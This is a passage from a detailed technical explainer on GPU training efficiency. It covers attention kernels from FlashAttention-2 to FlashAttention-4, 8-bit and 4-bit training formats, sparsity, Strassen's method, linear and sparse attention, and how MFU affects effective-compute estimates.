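A kernel about twice as fast made training with short texts only 4% to 8% faster, because attention was a small part of each step. With long texts, the gain was 29%. The best result corresponds to an MFU of 72%. This is far above the large runs described earlier, partly because eight GPUs lose little time to communication and partly because the operation count includes the half of the token grid that a language model doesn't use.

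On an H100, the same program reached 335 trillion FLOP/s, which is 46% faster than on the A100 but only 34% of the newer chip's peak. Dao expected the H100's new instructions to make it another 1.5 to 2 times faster, reaching 50% to 68% of peak. FlashAttention-3 (2024) uses those instructions, which let the chip fetch data and multiply matrices in the background. Some groups of threads only move data while others only calculate, a technique called warp specialization (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *GPU-Tile-Sim*). FlashAttention-3 also alternates between two tiles, so the matrix units can process one while other units calculate the softmax of the second. NVIDIA changed the matrix instructions again in its next generation, Blackwell, and FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200.

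### The bottleneck on Blackwell

From the H100 to the B200, NVIDIA doubled the number of matrix FLOP that each processing unit can perform per clock cycle, from 4,096 to 8,192. The unit for exponentials still calculates 16 per cycle, and on-chip memory still delivers 128 bytes per cycle. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, worked out how many cycles each of these resources needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with d at 128:

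| Pass | Matrix units | Exponential unit | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1,024 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Backward | 2,560 | 1,024 | 3,328 |

In the forward pass on an H100, the matrix units spend 2,048 cycles on each tile, twice as long as the exponentials take. On a B200, the matrix work and the exponentials take equally long, so a kernel that did them one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time. In the backward pass, on-chip memory access takes 30% more cycles than the matrix work, so the matrix units would sometimes be idle even with perfect overlap.

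FlashAttention-4 therefore spends less time on exponentials, rescaling and on-chip traffic. It alternates between tiles, as version 3 did, and calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units. A cubic polynomial has an error of at most 0.009%, while rounding to 16 bits introduces errors of up to 0.39%, so the approximation makes almost no difference to the result.

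The kernel also skips most corrections to the running output. It keeps the old maximum unless a new one would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. In the example above, the second tile changes the scale by a factor of only e² ≈ 7.4, so FlashAttention-4 would keep m at 2 and add e² × 30 and e¹ × 40 to the output. This gives O = 354.08 and ℓ = 11.475, so O/ℓ is again 30.86.

For the backward pass, Zadouri and colleagues used a Blackwell feature that lets two processing units share a matrix multiplication, each loading half of one input. This cut the time spent on on-chip traffic from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, which is 5% more than the matrix units need.

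At its fastest, FlashAttention-4 runs at 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. In the forward pass, it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. FlashAttention-4's developers then helped NVIDIA adopt many of the same techniques, so the latest cuDNN is about as fast, according to their blog post, *FlashAttention-4*.

### Shrinking gains on one chip

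The best attention speed rose sevenfold, from 230 trillion FLOP/s with FlashAttention-2 on the A100 to 1,613 trillion with FlashAttention-4 on the B200, while the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 kept attention fast on new hardware, but attention reached a slightly smaller share of the chip's peak speed in 2026 than in 2023.

The speed gains on any one chip have become much smaller. On the A100, the original FlashAttention was 5.7 times as fast as standard attention in the GPT-2 test, and its successor roughly doubled that speed. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was 10% to 30% faster in the forward pass than a library NVIDIA had already optimized. In September 2026, engineers at Meta and Colfax Research gained a further 7.3%.

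*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes this newer kernel. In dense attention, where every token attends to every other, the kernel subtracts one fixed number from all scores instead of the running maximum. The final division cancels the effect of any such number, so the result is the same in exact arithmetic, provided the exponentials stay within the range of the number format. The kernel also replaces every exponential in dense attention with an approximation that takes less computation.

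The 7.3% is a geometric mean over the 24 cases of FlashAttention-4's own test grid with d at 128, and it hides large differences:

| Type of attention | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.0% faster | 10.4% faster |
| Causal (earlier tokens only) | 1.5% slower | 8.0% faster |

The combined gain is 3.1% for causal attention, which language models like GPT-2 use. Causal attention's tiles give the chip less work to do in parallel, so the matrix units still wait for the softmax weights even without rescaling.

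The new kernel gains some of its speed by being less precise. Both kernels passed the same accuracy test, but the new one's largest relative error in the query gradient was 1.5%, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. Stashuk and colleagues checked accuracy on one set of random inputs per length, so we don't know whether the larger error would affect a network's training. Their code isn't public, so other engineers can't yet repeat the measurements.

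The dense forward pass has very little left to gain. Stashuk and colleagues profiled the new kernel on a B200 limited to 750 watts. In that profile, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would increase speed by only 3.7%. In a benchmark under the same power limit, the kernel averaged an estimated 1,128 trillion FLOP/s, about half of peak. Because the matrix units were so rarely idle, most of the shortfall probably comes from a lower clock speed, which a better kernel can raise only by using less power. Lower precision would raise the peak itself, and *FLAMIA* (2026) and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) present attention kernels that use 4-bit arithmetic.

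Some gains also depend on the exact chip. NVIDIA doubled the speed of exponentials in the B300 and GB300, which relieves the bottleneck that the new kernel was designed to avoid. The kernel was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 at dense forward attention on the B200, but the combined figures from Stashuk and colleagues' tests on a GB300 imply that it was about 1% slower there.

By Amdahl's law, the 3.1% gain in causal attention speeds up a training step by only 0.9% if attention takes up 30% of it.

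## How much further can lower numerical precision go?

When a kernel already keeps a chip's matrix units busy, engineers can still make it faster by using numbers with fewer bits. Recent chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers about twice as fast again. But numbers with fewer bits are less precise, so a network trained this way may learn less from the same text.

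### Range, rounding and shared scales

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that sets the number's size in powers of two, and the rest hold a fraction. More exponent bits widen the range of values the format can represent, and more fraction bits reduce the gaps between them.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error (above the smallest values) |
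|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.000006% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Many numbers in a network are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. The training program therefore divides a group of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards.

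Dividing 0.0055, −0.013, 0.0006 and 0.024 by a scale of 0.004 gives 1.375, −3.25, 0.15 and 6. After rounding to the nearest values the format can represent and multiplying back, the four numbers are 0.006, −0.012, 0 and 0.024. If the group also contained 0.24, the scale would have to be ten times larger, and the same four numbers would become 0, −0.02, 0 and 0.02. An outlier reduces the precision of the other numbers that share its scale, so low-precision formats give each small block of numbers its own scale.

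MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 are two competing 4-bit formats of this kind. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025). In the example, the smallest power of two that keeps 0.024 within range is 0.0078. With that scale, the largest number becomes about 3, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4 allows a scale close to 0.004, which makes the largest number about 6. Including the scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, against 4.25 for MXFP4.

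NVFP4's block scales also have a limited range, so the format adds a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. If a block scale rounds to zero, every value in its block becomes zero too. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* tested attention weights over 4,096 tokens, where most weights are tiny. Adding an extra factor reduced the share of block scales that rounded to zero from 99.6% to none.

### Peak throughput at each precision

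NVIDIA often quotes peak speeds for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, for which the peak is usually half as high. The table gives dense peaks per GPU in quadrillion FLOP/s, calculated from NVIDIA's figures for eight-GPU systems and, for the new Rubin chip, from NVIDIA's specification. Lenovo Press, which documents servers built on these chips, lists the same dense peaks for the B200.

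| Precision | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, shortened to 19 bits (TF32) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 16-bit | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | none | 9 | 13.5 | 35 |

Starting from 16 bits, each halving of precision doubles the B200's peak speed. This doubling is a design choice, not an automatic result of using fewer bits. The chip handles 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, according to conference slides from NVIDIA (2024). The B300's peak speed is three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, but its 64-bit peak is only about a thirtieth of the B200's, so NVIDIA seems to have given up 64-bit speed to gain 4-bit speed.

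Much of the recent growth in hardware speed is available only at low precision. From the B200 to Rubin, peak 16-bit throughput rose 1.8-fold, while peak 4-bit throughput rose 3.9-fold. A company that trains at 16 bits on Rubin chips can reach at most 11% of their peak 4-bit throughput.

### Training at 8 and 4 bits

Low-precision training always mixes number formats. The linear layers, which multiply each token's numbers by a grid of parameters, run these matrix multiplications at 8 or 4 bits. The optimizer usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because a single training step changes most of them by too little to register in a lower-precision format.

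DeepSeek showed in 2024 that 8-bit training works for a very large model by training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its technical report compares 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The 8-bit loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss.

NVIDIA's researchers then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an 8-bit run. The 4-bit loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. On coding, the scores were 56.7% and 59.5%. The researchers suspect the coding difference may be noise.

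Training diverged, meaning that the loss went up instead of down, when every linear layer ran at 4 bits. The researchers therefore kept 16% of these layers at 16 bits, most of them at the end of the network, and left attention and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) at their original precision. They also used stochastic rounding for gradients, the numbers that determine how much each parameter changes. It rounds 2.2 to 2 in 80% of cases and to 3 in the other 20%, instead of always to 2, so the errors average out over many steps. For part of the backward pass, the program also adds and subtracts the numbers in each group in a partly random pattern, called a random Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication leaves their product unchanged. Removing any of these techniques made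 the loss worse.

NVIDIA has since trained much larger models this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens at 4 bits. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network at 16 bits for stability, along with the embeddings and the layers that prepare attention's inputs and outputs. One type of layer runs at 8 bits because too many of its numbers became zero at 4 bits in smaller tests. By the end of training, 7% of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero, so they were learning nothing from the current text. A smaller model had about three times as many zero gradients after a trillion tokens at 4 bits as after a trillion at 16. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched a partly trained 4-bit model to 16 bits.

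The largest of these models, with 550 billion parameters and 55 billion active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA branched off from the run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each branch at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second copy entirely at 16 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average gap below 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a full comparison, because a model switched briefly to 16 bits may not recover everything it would have learned at 16 bits from the start. The last branch ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but by then the loss was diverging at both precisions.

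*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports full 16-bit comparisons on smaller models. Its recipe combines the best techniques from several earlier ones and keeps the last 15% of the network at 16 bits.

| 4-bit run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (2025) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Full 8-bit run | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
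| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short 16-bit branches | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Full 16-bit run | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Full 16-bit run | Under 0.81% |

Compared with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the new recipe narrowed the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the dense model and 0.36 on the other model. Some layers still needed 16 bits. With every linear layer at 4 bits, the dense model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of the recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first, so a short test can identify a recipe that fails outright but not the better of two workable ones.

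### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Is a loss gap of 1% small? Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, give a way to judge. A common form is

**loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E**

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five numbers to experiments. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose that lower precision acts like a smaller model. In the version that *QuEST* (2025) uses, N becomes N × eff(P), where eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that still count at precision P.

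Suppose a model has a loss of 2, of which the first term contributes 0.2, and α is 1/3. If 4-bit training leaves 80% of the parameters effective, the first term rises by 7.7% and the total loss by only 0.8%. To recover the original loss, the model needs 25% more parameters and therefore about 25% more FLOP, which corresponds to a CEG of 0.8. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled the training speed, the net gain would be 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. These numbers are made up, but the 0.8% rise in loss is about the size that Agrusa and colleagues measured.

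The penalty in this formula stays the same however long the model trains, while the data term, B / D^β, keeps shrinking. Low precision therefore accounts for a growing share of the loss that could still be removed. Once the data term is smaller than the penalty, only a larger model, not more text, can make up for the low precision.

Developers often train a model at high precision and then round its parameters to make it cheaper to run. This rounding does more damage to heavily trained models. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grows with the amount of training data, until further training makes the rounded model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites similar work by Ouyang and colleagues, in which rounding did little harm to undertrained models but removed much of the performance of fully trained ones.

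These laws are a rough guide. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that most of what researchers know about low-precision scaling comes from experiments rather than theory. A single multiplier on N may also be too simple. Agrusa and colleagues describe earlier work that treats rounding errors in the forward pass as a loss of parameters and biased gradients as a loss of data. Smooth formulas of this kind would not have predicted that a run would diverge after 300 billion tokens.

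### Why 4-bit attention falls short

NVIDIA's 4-bit recipes keep the attention calculation at higher precision, and attempts to lower it show that real programs may gain little of the higher peak speed. In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) tested attention kernels for running trained models on a data-centre Blackwell GPU, with texts of about 64,000 tokens. The table gives the precision of the two matrix multiplications in attention, one for the scores and one for the values.

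| Scores / values | Faster multiplication in theory | Measured speedup of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit / 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.11× |
| 4-bit / 8-bit | 2.67× | 1.38× |
| 4-bit / 4-bit | 4.00× | 0.87× |

At 16 bits, the multiplications took 1,024 of the 1,707 cycles that the kernel spent on each block. Eliminating them would make attention only 2.5 times faster. With the 4-bit and 8-bit combination, the multiplications took 384 cycles, but the remaining work, mostly the softmax and data movement, grew from 683 cycles to 851.

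The all-4-bit kernel was slower than the 16-bit one because the softmax weights are new for every block. The kernel has to find the largest weight in each group of 16, calculate a scale and round the weights before it can multiply them. It also has to copy the weights, because Blackwell's 4-bit instructions, unlike its 8-bit ones, can't read them from the on-chip memory where the softmax leaves them.

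The kernel in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* avoids some of this work by converting scores directly into 4-bit weights without first calculating exact exponentials. Its forward pass is up to 2.13 times as fast as 16-bit attention at favourable sizes, with inputs already converted to 4 bits. A related version that uses 8-bit numbers for part of the work sped up a complete training update of an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.14. Every training run that used MXFP4 for both the weights and the values diverged.

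The B300 speeds up the softmax, computing 10.7 trillion exponentials per second compared with the B200's 5 trillion, according to NVIDIA, but the conversion and copying are still needed.

Whole training runs lose much of the nominal gain too. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 before switching to 16 bits. The 4-bit stage ran about 20% faster than 16-bit training, although the peak rate for 4-bit multiplications is at least four times the 16-bit rate. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 22% of each training step fourfold would give the same result. Multiplications probably took up more of the step than that, with scaling and rounding using some of the time saved. At a speedup of 1.2, a CEG of 0.8 would leave the developers slightly worse off than at 16 bits.

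### The remaining halvings

Below 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each halving doubled the peak speed, arithmetic would become four times faster. None of the NVIDIA chips in the table has a listed peak below 4 bits, so a 2-bit run on them would save memory but wouldn't make the arithmetic any faster. The many companies that still train on H100s can't even get the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic.

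The last reductions in precision may also lose too much learning to be worth building hardware for. QuEST achieved stable training with 1-bit parameters and 1-bit intermediate results, but 4 bits gave a slightly better trade-off than 3 and a better one than any higher precision tested. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models the effective number of parameters as a curve that flattens as bits increase, so removing a bit reduces that number more at 2 bits than at 8. Better training recipes could still shift the best trade-off, which QuEST moved down to around 4 bits compared with earlier methods.

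Lower precision is hard to assign to one kind of gain. For example, moving a training run from 16 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a B200 raises peak throughput ninefold. The newer chip contributes a factor of 2.25 at the same precision. Going to 8 bits contributes a factor of 2, which the engineers could have achieved on the H100 as a systems gain. The last factor of 2 requires both the B200's 4-bit circuits and a training recipe that can use them. A forecaster who measures hardware growth by 4-bit peaks and also counts this last factor as software progress would be making the double-counting error that Byrnes describes. If 4-bit training has a CEG of 0.8, the ninefold rise in peak throughput is worth at most a 7.2-fold rise in effective compute.

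## Why do many reductions in arithmetic fail to save time?

Low-precision training speeds up arithmetic at some cost to learning. Many other methods make the opposite trade: they need fewer FLOP but leave more of the chip idle. On the same chips and at the same precision, the training-time identity gives

**speedup = reduction in FLOP × (new MFU / old MFU)**

A method that needs a tenth of the FLOP saves no time if MFU also falls to a tenth of its previous value. GPUs work best on large, regular matrix multiplications, and the usual way to cut arithmetic is to break those multiplications up.

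### Depthwise convolutions

Image networks provide the clearest measurements. They represent a picture as a stack of number grids called channels, each recording one feature at every position. An ordinary convolution computes each output number from a small patch, often 3 × 3, of every input channel. A depthwise convolution uses a patch of only one channel, so a layer with 96 channels needs 1/96 as much arithmetic.

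Chen, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Run, Don't Walk*, timed stacks of ten such layers on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti. In the table, each multiplication and each addition counts as one FLOP.

| Type of convolution | FLOP per image | Images per second | Trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 billion | 3,010 | 15.6 |
| Channels in 16 separate groups | 0.32 billion | 2,888 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary, on a quarter of the channels | 0.32 billion | 9,215 | 3.0 |
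| Depthwise | 0.054 billion | 11,940 | 0.6 |

The depthwise layers ran only four times faster than the ordinary ones, because the GPU's speed in FLOP/s fell 24-fold. The grouped layers needed 16 times less arithmetic than the ordinary ones but ran slightly slower.

Most of this is due to memory traffic. A depthwise layer still reads and writes every channel. At 16 bits per number, the ordinary layer moves about 1.4 million bytes per image and the depthwise layer 1.2 million. Arithmetic intensity therefore falls from 380 FLOP per byte to 4.5. An H100 has a ridge point of 295 FLOP per byte, so the depthwise layer can reach at most 1.5% of its peak throughput. Chen and colleagues' own design, in the third row, leaves three-quarters of the channels untouched. It needs as many FLOP as the grouped version but about a quarter of the memory traffic, and it ran three times faster.

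Much of a matrix unit can also go unused. Google's TPUs multiply numbers in a 128 × 128 grid, and a 3 × 3 depthwise filter can use at most 9/128 of it, or 7%, according to *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021).

A GPU also takes time to start each kernel, however little arithmetic the kernel does. In *ShuffleNet V2*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced one convolution with four smaller ones in sequence and kept the total FLOP constant. The GPU ran the four convolutions 3.3 times slower than the original with 128 channels, but only 1.2 times slower with 512 channels, because each kernel did more work. Likewise, the largest ShuffleNet V2 network needs 14 times as many FLOP as the smallest but takes only about twice as long per batch.

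The choice of measure can change which network looks best. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers on a V100 GPU. EfficientNets, which their designers had optimized for FLOP, were among the most accurate for a given amount of arithmetic, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed.

Engineers can recover some of the lost speed. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes a kernel that fuses a depthwise layer with its neighbours, which makes the whole block compute-bound. *LowFormer* (2024) uses ordinary convolutions in such blocks instead, which increases the arithmetic but often shortens the running time.

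### Zeros in a matrix

Engineers can often set many of a network's parameters to zero without losing much accuracy, then skip the multiplications by zero. When the zeros can be anywhere, this often cuts the theoretical amount of arithmetic by orders of magnitude, but Dehghani and colleagues point out that the speedup is much smaller. The program has to store the position of each nonzero parameter and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory, which takes time.

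Matrix units can't skip scattered zeros, because they process whole tiles. If 90% of the parameters are zero at random positions, the chance that a 16 × 16 tile contains only zeros is about two in a trillion. The ordinary arithmetic units can skip individual zeros, but on an A100 they are 16 times slower than the matrix units. More than 94% of the parameters would have to be zero for the ordinary units to be faster, even if finding the nonzero parameters took no time.

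Since the A100, NVIDIA's matrix units have supported a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive parameters are zero. For the group 0, 0.3, 0 and −0.8, the chip stores only 0.3 and −0.8, each with a 2-bit label for its position. It uses the labels to pick out the second and fourth inputs, then does two multiplications instead of four. With 16-bit parameters, the group takes up 36 bits instead of 64. Peak speed doubles, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports speedups of nearly 2 for large 8-bit multiplications on an A100.

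Chips do run 2:4 sparsity faster, but the strict pattern can make a model much less accurate. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SlideSparse*, report that it cut the reasoning accuracy of the language model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%. Removing only two parameters in every eight preserves accuracy, but the chips have no circuits for that pattern. To use the 2:4 circuits anyway, Shao and colleagues cover each group of eight with three overlapping windows of four and divide the six remaining parameters among them. The chip processes these 12 positions at double speed, so they take as long as six normally would. The original group has eight, so the theoretical speedup is 8/6, or 1.33. They measured the same speedup on a model with 7 billion parameters.

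These results are for running trained models. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that in training, the backward pass reads the parameter matrix down its columns instead of along its rows. Two zeros in every four numbers along a row don't guarantee two in every four down a column, so the hardware can't use the same pattern in both directions.

### Fast matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and 18 additions. The method also works when the four entries are large matrices. Each level of splitting then removes an eighth of the multiplications, and the extra additions are a tiny share of the total FLOP.

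The additions in Strassen's method take a large share of the time. An H100 needs at least 1.11 milliseconds to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 16 bits. One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, which would save about 0.14 milliseconds at that speed. If separate kernels carry out the 18 additions, they move 1.8 billion bytes, which takes at least 0.54 milliseconds. By the same calculation, the method would break even on matrices about 32,000 numbers wide. On a V100, which has less peak throughput relative to its bandwidth, the break-even width is about 15,000.

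In measurements, Strassen's method has saved time only on large matrices. It needs fewer operations for matrices as small as 16 × 16, according to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025), but earlier CPU and GPU programs began to save time only at widths between about 900 and 20,000. The paper attributes this gap to irregularities such as the extra reading and writing of intermediate matrices. Fusion can reduce this reading and writing, and *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites GPU versions that work well, one of them at 64-bit precision. Matrix units are slower at that precision, so each multiplication avoided saves more time. Neural networks run at low precision, where the rounding errors from Strassen's additions matter more, and many of their matrix multiplications are too small to benefit.

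AI systems have since found methods with even fewer multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022, AlphaTensor, a system from Google DeepMind, found a method with 47 that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for ordinary numbers, although its formulas use complex numbers. Going from 49 to 48 removes only 2% of the multiplications and doesn't solve the memory problem. For a network's real-valued matrices, the original version would add more multiplications than it removes, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

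### Linear attention

For a text of N tokens, one causal attention head of dimension d takes about 2N²d FLOP, half of what it would take to compute all token pairs. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a running summary, a d × d matrix. Updating and reading the summary take about 4d² FLOP per token, or 4Nd² for the whole text. When d is 128, linear attention needs less arithmetic than causal attention for any text longer than 256 tokens.

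Approximate attention methods save time only when the text is long enough. Dao and colleagues tested several whose computation grows in proportion to text length, and on an A100 these began to overtake the original FlashAttention at 512 to 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of exact attention, which would move the crossover to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens if the approximate methods got no faster.

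A kernel that processed one token at a time and kept the summary in main memory would do only about one FLOP per byte moved, so an H100 would run at 0.3% of its peak. Practical kernels instead divide the text into chunks, use attention-style matrix multiplications within each chunk, and pass only the summary from one chunk to the next. This adds arithmetic but makes the kernel faster.

*Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) removed a limit on chunk size that had typically restricted earlier kernels to 64 tokens. At a text length of 8,192 tokens, chunks of 128 to 256 tokens were fastest. Larger chunks have higher arithmetic intensity, but the added arithmetic outweighs the benefit, so Beck and colleagues warn against choosing a chunk size by FLOP/s alone. In training on H100s, their kernels were faster than FlashAttention-3 only on longer texts. Their largest networks,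 with 1.4 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better than a comparable Transformer, but they are far smaller than today's leading models.

### Savings that fit the chip

Sparse attention applies the ordinary attention calculation to only some of the earlier tokens. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains why many versions save less time than expected. Some methods pick individual tokens scattered through memory, which rules out fast kernels like FlashAttention. Others let each head choose its own tokens even when several heads share the same keys and values, so the chip has to load every token that any of those heads chose.

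Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, designed their method to address these problems. It selects whole blocks of neighbouring tokens, which a GPU can read quickly and pass to its matrix units, and heads that share keys and values also share the selection. To choose the blocks with little extra computation, the method reuses scores from a separate attention step over compressed summaries of the text. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with it on 260 billion tokens. On average, the model did better than one with full attention, and it was substantially faster on texts of 64,000 tokens in both the forward and backward passes.

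DeepSeek then put a different version into a public model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens, and attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 60. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but it has few heads and can run at 8 bits. The model selects individual tokens rather than blocks, but all heads share each token's stored entry, so the chip can use each entry it reads from memory in many calculations. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality and a significant overall speedup on long texts. DeepSeek's program reads short prompts using ordinary attention with a mask that imitates the selection, because that is faster.

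Longer texts allow larger gains. At 10 million tokens, the block-based method MoBA skips 95% of the attention calculation, according to the survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025). In theory, this would make attention 20 times faster, but the measured speedup is 16 times. By Amdahl's law, the rest of the network then limits any further gain. In the models that *Layerwise Repacking* (2026) profiled, expert layers and other matrix multiplications took up most of the running time in layers with sparse attention.

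Mixture-of-experts layers are the most widely used success of this kind. They skip most of the network's parameters, but each expert that runs is a dense block of matrix multiplications. Dehghani and colleagues found that Switch Transformer, an early model of this type, achieved higher quality than an ordinary Transformer at the same FLOP and at the same speed, despite the overhead of routing. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 18 times fewer FLOP than a dense model of the same size. Even if routing and communication halved its MFU, it would still run about nine times faster. A dense model of that size would probably perform better, so the CEG is smaller than this.

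### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. She uses examples from early computer science to show how a poor fit can make a good idea look like a failure. She also warns that as chips become more specialized, exploring ideas that don't suit them becomes more expensive.

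The Transformer's replacement of the LSTM, the leading type of network for text before 2017, fits this argument. An LSTM reads one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, an LSTM layer takes 1,024 steps in sequence, and each step uses the layer's parameters on only 16 tokens. If the parameters are read from main memory at every step, the arithmetic intensity is about 16 FLOP per byte, which limits an H100 to 5% of its peak. During training, a Transformer layer processes all 16,384 tokens together. An LSTM that needed a third of the FLOP would still train more slowly if its MFU were a tenth of the Transformer's.

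It is hard to know how much of the Transformer's success came from this advantage, because nobody has spent years building chips and kernels for LSTMs on the same scale. The Transformer also learns more per FLOP in large training runs, so hardware can't be the whole explanation. Dehghani and colleagues describe how an early lead can grow. When a method seems to train faster, people use it more and therefore optimize it more. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which are an alternative to today's language models and lack efficient hardware.

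A poor fit with current chips can be temporary. The networks that Beck and colleagues tested descend from the LSTM, but their designers removed the nonlinear link between steps so that a GPU can process many tokens at once. Chip designers also adapt hardware to suit particular methods, as NVIDIA did when it doubled the speed of exponentials for attention, but this mostly helps methods that are already popular.

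### Discounting a gain in FLOP

A method's training speedup is its CEG multiplied by the ratio of its new MFU to the old one. If a new architecture has a CEG of 4 but lowers MFU from 40% to 20%, roughly the difference between Llama 3's run and Beam's, training becomes only twice as fast. A method with a CEG of 1.3 saves almost no time if MFU falls from 40% to 31%.

The correction to an effective compute estimate depends on how the forecaster measures physical compute. If the forecaster counts the arithmetic that the chips actually performed, that count already reflects the lower MFU, so the full CEG of 4 applies. If the forecaster instead multiplies the number of chips by peak throughput, time and a customary MFU of 40%, the architecture's gain is only 2.

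Better kernels can later recover some of the lost speedup. If engineers bring the new architecture back to 40% MFU, the systems gain of 2 raises the total speedup to 4. A researcher who compares training times before anyone has written those kernels may therefore reject an architecture that would have been faster with them.

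## How well do research experiments use their GPUs?

Flagship training runs can reach an MFU of around 40% because engineers tune them extensively. Most experiments get far less tuning. A researcher comparing two optimizers might train a small network on one GPU for an hour, using code written the day before. Studies of GPU clusters show that small jobs like this often leave most of the chip idle, so research could become cheaper without any new kernels. The savings depend on how much GPU time goes to such jobs.

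### Busy time, SM utilization and MFU

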